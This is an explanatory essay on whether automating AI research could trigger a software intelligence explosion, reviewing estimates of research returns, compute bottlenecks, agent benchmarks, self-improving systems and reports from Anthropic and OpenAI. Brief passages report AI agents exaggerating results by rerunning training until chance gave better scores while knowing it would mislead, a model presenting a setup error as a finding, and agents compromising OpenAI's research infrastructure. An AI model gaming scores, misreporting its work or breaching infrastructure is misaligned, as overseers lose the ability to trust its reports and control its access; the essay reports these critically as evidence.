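An explosion driven by software alone depends on r for AI algorithms, which economists have measured less thoroughly than Moore's law. They usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown at steady rates for a while.

Computer chess has some of the best data. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers constantly improve, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its rising Elo rating into efficiency, treating each gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling the program's speed. They estimate r at 0.83, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.53 to 1.12, so chess software probably falls slightly short of the threshold.

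According to Forethought, estimates of r across several areas of software run from 0.8 to 3.5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. They put r between 1 and 4.

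Raw figures like these need adjusting. Efficiency figures leave out progress that lets AI systems do new things, and including it would raise r. But some past progress came from growing supplies of computing power, which would be fixed in a software-only explosion, and excluding that progress lowers r. After adjusting for progress other than efficiency gains and for several other factors, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50 per cent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

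The table adds two estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and one from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Its last column converts r into the factor by which the research needed for a doubling rises from one doubling to the next. Acceleration requires this factor to be below 2.

| Field | Source | r | Range | Factor per doubling |
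|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | not given here | 16 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 |
| AI models, cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 |
| AI software, adjusted | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 |
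| Computer chips | Forethought | about 5 | not given | 1.1 |

Most of the central estimates for AI software are above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. The studies share several data sources, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

Deciding whom to count as a researcher is a large source of error. For a chess program, that could mean the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who writes programs that play games. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. If efficiency and the narrow group both double every year, r is 1. If the broad group grows by only 40 per cent a year, counting it instead gives an r of about 2 for the same progress.

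Fast hiring can also make r look too low, because headcount then overstates research effort. A laboratory that doubles its staff in a year may not double its useful research, since the new staff have to learn the work and may be less able than earlier hires. Copies of an AI system would avoid this problem but might duplicate more work, and nothing in the historical record shows which effect on r would be larger.

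### Efficiency and capability

In the simplest growth model, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, noting that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given quantity of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks people still have to do, while capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

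The efficiency estimate starts with the computing power that a model needs to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding improvements in chips, that requirement has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because this figure comes from only a few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from the training of models. The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is just above 1. With the GPQA figure alone, r would be about 1.36.

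Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the research work still done by people. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the threshold is again 1.

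This second estimate is weakly supported. It depends on how research time divides between short and long tasks, which Tadepalli takes from 96 tasks in METR's tests. METR chose those tasks to measure AI systems, so they may not resemble real research work. If real research contains more very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon would automate less. The calculation also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The estimate is still useful because it turns assumption 1, that machines can do AI research about as well as people, into a question of how fast the human share of the work shrinks.

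Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 per cent, only efficiency did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges and on data from a period when people did nearly all the research.

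Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Companies that train and run the leading models could measure this rate far more accurately than outsiders can.

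### Can researchers replace computing power?

Tadepalli's calculation includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Experiments in AI research use a great deal of it, and the supply would be fixed in a software-only explosion. This limit is the part of assumption 4 about waiting for computing power.

Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with a case in which computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing power then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, because 2 to the power of one-third is 1.26. This divides the effective r by three, so the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range falls to only slightly above 1.

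That calculation assumes a particular relationship between labour and computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the relationship by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

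If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. More or better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through more careful experimental design, and the usual condition that r must exceed 1 applies. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of computing caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

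The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but include only 27 yearly observations because the companies started at different times. In the first version of the analysis, which counts raw computing power, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing are strong substitutes. In the second version, which counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

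A hypothetical example shows how the same history can give opposite answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace people with computers, and σ is 2. But suppose its largest model has also become a hundred times bigger. Each researcher can then run the same number of full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to pay. The company did not cut back on experiments when they became more expensive, so σ is 0.

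The right version depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Raw computing power is the better measure if results from a model a thousandth of the size usually hold at full size, but the number of large experiments matters more if many results appear only at full size.

The data are not good enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A different ratio would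 not affect the estimate if it had stayed the same every year, but nobody has shown that it did.

The first estimate also depends on the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1.

In research generally, researchers and equipment seem to be closer to complements than substitutes. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between the two, using US data from 1968 to 2019 and measuring output by patent applications. AI research could differ, because a computer can run many more kinds of experiment than a particle accelerator can.

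A large burst of progress could occur even if computing is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about thirty times faster. That rules out singular growth, but a year's progress would take less than two weeks.

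All of these estimates describe how people use computers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the thinking in their data and that all researchers are alike. AI researchers might get more information out of each experiment than people do, or they might run many wasteful ones because their labor costs little. The companies' past spending can't show which of these AI researchers would do.

### Progress that depends on scale

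Estimates of r for AI usually treat the efficiency of algorithms as a single number for small and large models alike, but the gain from many improvements in computing depends on the size of the problem. A simple method of sorting a list takes about n² steps for n items, while a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Someone who sorted only short lists would gain much less from the better method and would greatly underestimate how much it helps with long ones.

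*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025) found a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report its estimates for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for runs the size of those for leading models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold at small scale and 98-fold at large scale.

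The difference is large enough to change whether r exceeds the threshold for an explosion. Dividing both rates by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of laboratory staff gives an r of about 1.07 at the largest scale, slightly above the threshold, and 0.47 at small scale, far below it. Both values are for the same researchers in the same years.

This matters for assumption 3, because it changes how much an improvement helps, and for assumption 4, because some improvements are useful only with more computing power. Training runs were growing quickly while past progress was made, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from using them on larger runs. In a software-only explosion, the runs would stop growing, and r could be closer to the lower figure.

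It could also be higher than that if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the pattern partly reflects what companies chose to work on. They point out that university laboratories, which have far fewer chips, already do some work on algorithms for small runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have strong reason to do much more of it. No leading laboratory has yet faced that limit, so there are no historical figures for how quickly such algorithms would improve.

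## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

The historical statistics describe research that people did, so they can't show how well machines would do it. Since 2024 researchers have tested this by giving AI agents research problems and comparing their work with human experts' work. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it run programs, read files and keep working for hours or days on its own. The experiments provide evidence about the first four assumptions behind a take-off: machines can do AI research about as well as people, better machines do it better, each improvement helps research more than it makes further research harder, and no slow step holds up the loop.

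### Problems with a score

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was one of the first comparisons of AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. It has seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster, and a program can score every answer. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to reproduce recent machine-learning papers from scratch. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training earned about 41 per cent of the marks in 48 hours, compared with about 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. As in RE-Bench, the agent led in the early hours and then fell behind.

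Those models are long out of date, but METR found the same pattern in July 2026 when it compared people and agents by cost instead of hours. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than 90 seconds in March 2026. METR interviewed two of them and used a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to cut the time by each further 1 per cent. It then gave six models about $10,000 each to improve a record from March.

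The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent achieves as much as the same money would buy in human work. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300, and at that budget it improved the record by about 1.3 per cent. With $10,000 it improved the record by only about 1.5 per cent, while people would have improved it by about 4 per cent.

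The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human progress, which METR could only estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The evidence on how the agents progressed is firmer than the dollar figures. They found their main improvements fairly early and then mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's, because some changes were brittle tricks that worked only at the exact finishing line. But the maintainer admired a few of the ideas, including GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data.

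Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. This supports assumption 2, since better models did better research on the same problem with the same budget.

The speedrun also has some bearing on assumptions 3 and 4. Each 1 per cent cut in training time took about the same human effort even as the total time halved, so ideas didn't become noticeably harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. One of the two contributors thought progress was limited by ideas rather than computing power, and both had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. The agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of their money on experiments. But the small model used in the contest trains in less than two minutes, so the results can't show how much a shortage of chips would slow research on models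 that take months to train.

### Research without a score

Much of research is choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognizing when to give up on an idea, and no program can score these steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data is losing accuracy. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and money for chips.

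The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but they reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty machines. The agents' early ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas.

The agents lacked judgement. The one studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ran weak tests of its six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. The program that the agents used to review their drafts never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both spent less than half of their budget for running the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated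 one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

This is good evidence about those models on those two questions. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the original authors had worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A larger uncertainty is how much of the work at leading laboratories resembles these questions. If most progress there comes from raising well-defined scores, agents that can't write a good paper could still speed it up a great deal.

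*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had invented. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method produced no gain.

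The result for Fable 5 needs some caution because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. Having the right idea also wasn't enough, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of remembering the human paper from training but still fell short of its results. Agents apparently find it easier to run experiments without errors than to make a new method work well.

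Both Sol and Fable 5 also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy sceptical reviewers. Whatever its cause, the exaggeration matters for assumption 4 because if a person has to check every result, checking becomes a slow step, and the researchers who could do it are scarce.

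*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents choose what to study. Two other AI models reviewed the five resulting papers and gave them average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought that the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. Marks from AI reviewers are weak evidence of quality, but these fit the human graders' complaints about competent work with little new in it.

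### Epoch's tests on its own work

A broader test of the newest models was based on work that Epoch's staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 six models attempted 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. People graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece, so the score doesn't mean that the models could take over 65 per cent of the work.

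One failure shows why the missing third matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automated laboratory that made this mistake could spend its next round of experiments following up a set-up error as if it were a discovery.

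In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent. If the tasks and grading were comparable with October's, Fable 5.2 was a large improvement on Fable 5.1. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in any loop where AI systems choose which improvements to keep.

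The strong form of Assumption 1 was therefore still false for these models, but the weaker form, that machines can do part of the work, is true. Epoch had already removed one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

### How much faster people work with AI

Most AI research still involves people, so it also matters how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

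The first trial used AI tools from early 2025, and METR started a second trial later that year. Returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated its benefit. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make such trials harder to run.

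Later measurements rely mainly on self-reports. Those collected by METR suggest that people are about twice as productive with AI, while Anthropic's survey of its engineers suggests a fourfold gain. Both figures may be too high, because developers in the first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If people who now report a doubling were wrong by the same factor, they would be about a third faster. The error may well have changed since that trial, and nobody has measured it for recent models.

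Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would not show how much it speeds up research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half spent waiting for experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, that half takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of coding.

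| Share of the work that is coding | Speed-up if coding is 10 times faster | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |

The share is small for some kinds of research. The NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting for a change that came to a fairly small piece of code. Typing the code faster would have saved little of that time, but an agent that could try the failed ideas by itself would save much more. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort may also reorganize their projects around it, so the fixed shares in the table are most reliable for the first months after a new tool arrives.

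METR's note *Q* (August 2026) looked for a speed-up by plotting public records of discoveries in several fields. The discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply, and that of mathematical results somewhat. The discovery of optimizations, the kind closest to AI research, had not accelerated dramatically. AI companies may be keeping their best optimizations secret, so the plots can't rule out a speed-up in their internal research.

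### Systems that improve part of themselves

None of the tests described so far uses its results to improve the AI system doing the research. Some other systems do this to a limited extent, or at least repeat a search for improvements many times without human involvement between rounds.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind (2025), uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. Another program scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. Google used it to improve code that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The code became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. As in the coding example, the overall gain was smaller because only part of the work became faster. That code must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. People chose what to optimize and how to score it, and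 Gemini's weights stayed fixed during the search.

In one sense this completed the feedback loop, because a Gemini model helped to train its successors. Google says it also cut one step of the work from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. But a 1 per cent saving in training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at designing code. Google's figures describe a single improvement, so they don't show whether later rounds gained more or less.

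The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent that examines its own failures and edits its own code, so the system that makes the changes also changes. Programs test each new version on programming problems and add it to an archive. Later rounds start with agents picked from this archive. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, and from 14 to 31 per cent on another test, Polyglot. The agents changed their tools and ways of working, but the language model inside them, the tests and parts of the search stayed the same.

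Its developers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. It also improved, but its gains tapered off sooner, so part of the full system's success came from agents that had become better at modifying agents. This is some of the most direct experimental evidence for assumption 2 inside a loop. It is less informative about assumption 3, because both versions used the same language model, were scored on a bounded test, and ran for a limited number of rounds.

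In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler set-up called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result is better. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. Together these cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent. Most of them were found on a smaller model and still worked on the larger one, which is some evidence that researchers can save computing power by running experiments on small models.

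The agent stayed fixed in this experiment, as did the data, the five-minute limit, the measure of success and Karpathy's written instructions. The model the agent was training got better, and the agent could use a record of earlier attempts, but its underlying ability was the same when it proposed the seven-hundredth change as when it proposed the first.

Several later systems searched on a larger scale. ASI-Evolve produced 1,350 new designs for language models over 1,773 rounds, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The best gained 0.97 points on the chosen tests, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. Kirgis and colleagues list several other systems, including runs by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. That result is compatible with METR's more modest one, since a search can beat a given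 human record even if further progress is still cheaper with people.

The successor closest to recursive self-improvement is probably AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026 as the first evidence of it. AIDE² improves the research process itself by changing the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. An outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. Using separate benchmarks makes it harder for the system to advance by learning the quirks of a single test. To support Weco's claim of recursive self-improvement, the improved loop would also have to be better at finding the next improvement to itself.

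### A better system and a better improver

This distinction is central to Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. They define the improver as whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Each round then has the form

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

In autoresearch, Karpathy's agent is the improver, and the version it improves is the training code of a small model. The code changes whenever the agent finds something useful, but the agent stays the same. Liu and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement only when the improver itself gets better. They argue that a long series of better agents doesn't establish this, because a fixed procedure could have produced them all.

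*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that language models that repeatedly criticize and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, the revisions often make the answers worse. The more successful systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on tests that people designed. In the paper's terms, nearly all current systems show "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework, and none has convincingly shown "strong" self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve.

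They suspect that strong self-improvement requires a system to form and use a sufficiently complete description of how it works, and they compare this to von Neumann's critical size for machines that build machines. Their theorems concern idealized programs, and they acknowledge that the theorems alone don't show that present models fall short. The requirement also seems too strict for the self-improvement loop in AI laboratories. People have made language models much better without a complete description of how the models work, and AI systems doing research could do the same by experiment.

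Gains can shrink even while the improver is getting better, if the remaining problems are harder. Suppose an improver raises a system's score from 20 to 30 in one round, and the system then improves the improver. In the next round, the new improver raises the score only from 30 to 35. To test whether the new improver is better than the old one, a researcher could run the old one on the same 30-point system with the same budget. If the old improver reaches only 32, the new one is 2.5 times as effective, since it gained 5 points instead of 2. The problems have become five times as hard, since the old improver gained 10 points in the first round and only 2 in this one.

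In that example, the added difficulty outweighs the improvement in research, so the gains shrink and the loop is below the onset threshold. If the new improver had been six times as effective, the second round would have brought 12 points instead of 5, and the gains would be growing. An experiment can measure assumption 3 in this form. The comparison run of the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close, but it doesn't separate the effect of better research from that of greater difficulty at each step, because the two versions built up different archives. Tests with a maximum score of 100 per cent are also a problem, since gains on them must eventually shrink however good the improver becomes.

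One round of an experiment can show whether AI agents can do a given piece of research, how much it costs, and whether a stronger model does it better. To learn whether the gains compound, researchers would need to run several rounds with a fixed supply of chips, using the system produced in each round as the researcher in the next. With leading models, each round would take months, and a company that kept its computing power fixed would fall behind its competitors.

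Each round of improvement takes little time and compute with a small model, but the experiment leaves out part of the self-improvement loop. An experimenter could train hundreds of versions of the NanoGPT speedrun's model in a day, but that model has about 124 million parameters and can't do research. A much larger model has to do the research, and it doesn't improve when the small model does.

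## What laboratories report and what experts expect

Only the companies that train the leading models can observe the whole improvement loop, including the code, the experiments and how chips are allocated. Outsiders have to estimate these. The companies also sell the models, so it makes sense to treat their statements as well informed but possibly biased. Independent researchers and forecasters usually have a smaller commercial stake, but most of them know only what the companies choose to release.

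### Anthropic's account of its own work

The most detailed of these statements is *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company was then worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in showing that its product makes engineers faster. But Favaro and Clark also argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of leading models, which suggests that the piece is more than an advertisement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

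In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the piece that reports these figures gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 instead of 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 in the baseline should make the multiple smaller.

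Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown, and that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

Some of the other evidence is closer to research:

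- **Speeding up training code.** Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so only the comparison between models and people means much.
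- **An open problem in AI safety.** The question was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.
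- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64 per cent of cases.

Only the last result concerns judgement, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic picked moments at which the person had gone wrong, so a model could often win just by suggesting something else. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise in scores on the first set, from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025, is more informative.

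Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its successors by itself. They think the second is most likely. They also argue that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, their evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can steer more and more work.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If staff direct eight times as much work, the company speeds up once. For the speed-up to compound, the model that the faster company builds must raise output again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The figures support the weak form of assumption 1, that machines can do part of AI research, and assumption 2, that better machines do more of it. They provide little evidence about assumption 3, on which the onset threshold depends.

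### Why code is a poor measure of research

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The figure counts lines of code, and a language model can easily use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Because code now takes less effort to write, staff also build tools and tidy up old programs that nobody would have bothered with before, and this work is usually worth less than the work they would have done anyway.

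Such counts can be misleading. According to Anthropic, users of GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed, saved about a billion changes there in 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, but few people would conclude that the world's software is improving 14 times as fast.

Suppose AI-written code is a third longer than human code, and 40 per cent of it would not have been worth writing by hand. Eight times as many lines would then be 3.6 times as much useful code. Suppose also that code and researchers' other work matter equally, with research output equal to the square root of their product. If the other work stays constant, research goes 1.9 times as fast. Both discounts are invented, though nobody outside Anthropic can show that they are wrong.

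The share of code that AI writes has a different problem, which is that companies define it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. About seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the 90 per cent forecast had probably not come true even at Anthropic. By mid-2026, later than Amodei had predicted, the company's leaders were putting the figure at 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, which the 80 per cent figure leaves out.

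### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that by April 2026 the company's models were writing or helping to write about 80 per cent of its code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in September 2026, reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organization did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the tenth who used it most were using more than $7,000 worth.

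These figures measure effort rather than results, since an agent that works all night on a dead end still adds to the total. Other figures in the same post are more useful. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

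OpenAI says in a post that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company set and defined the first goal itself, and also judged whether it had met it. Fortune nevertheless called the post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading laboratory. The post also includes admissions that are awkward for the company, including that OpenAI doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

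The post describes an episode that bears on assumption 8, that someone runs the loop and nobody stops it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. In August it moved work on its Astra models to more secure systems. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers assigned more chips to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. A company can evidently stop part of the loop when it wants to, but its researchers soon use the computing power for other work.

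Google has released much less. In a 2026 keynote, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. That figure covers all of Google, most of which does no AI research. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites his remark along with OpenAI's target.

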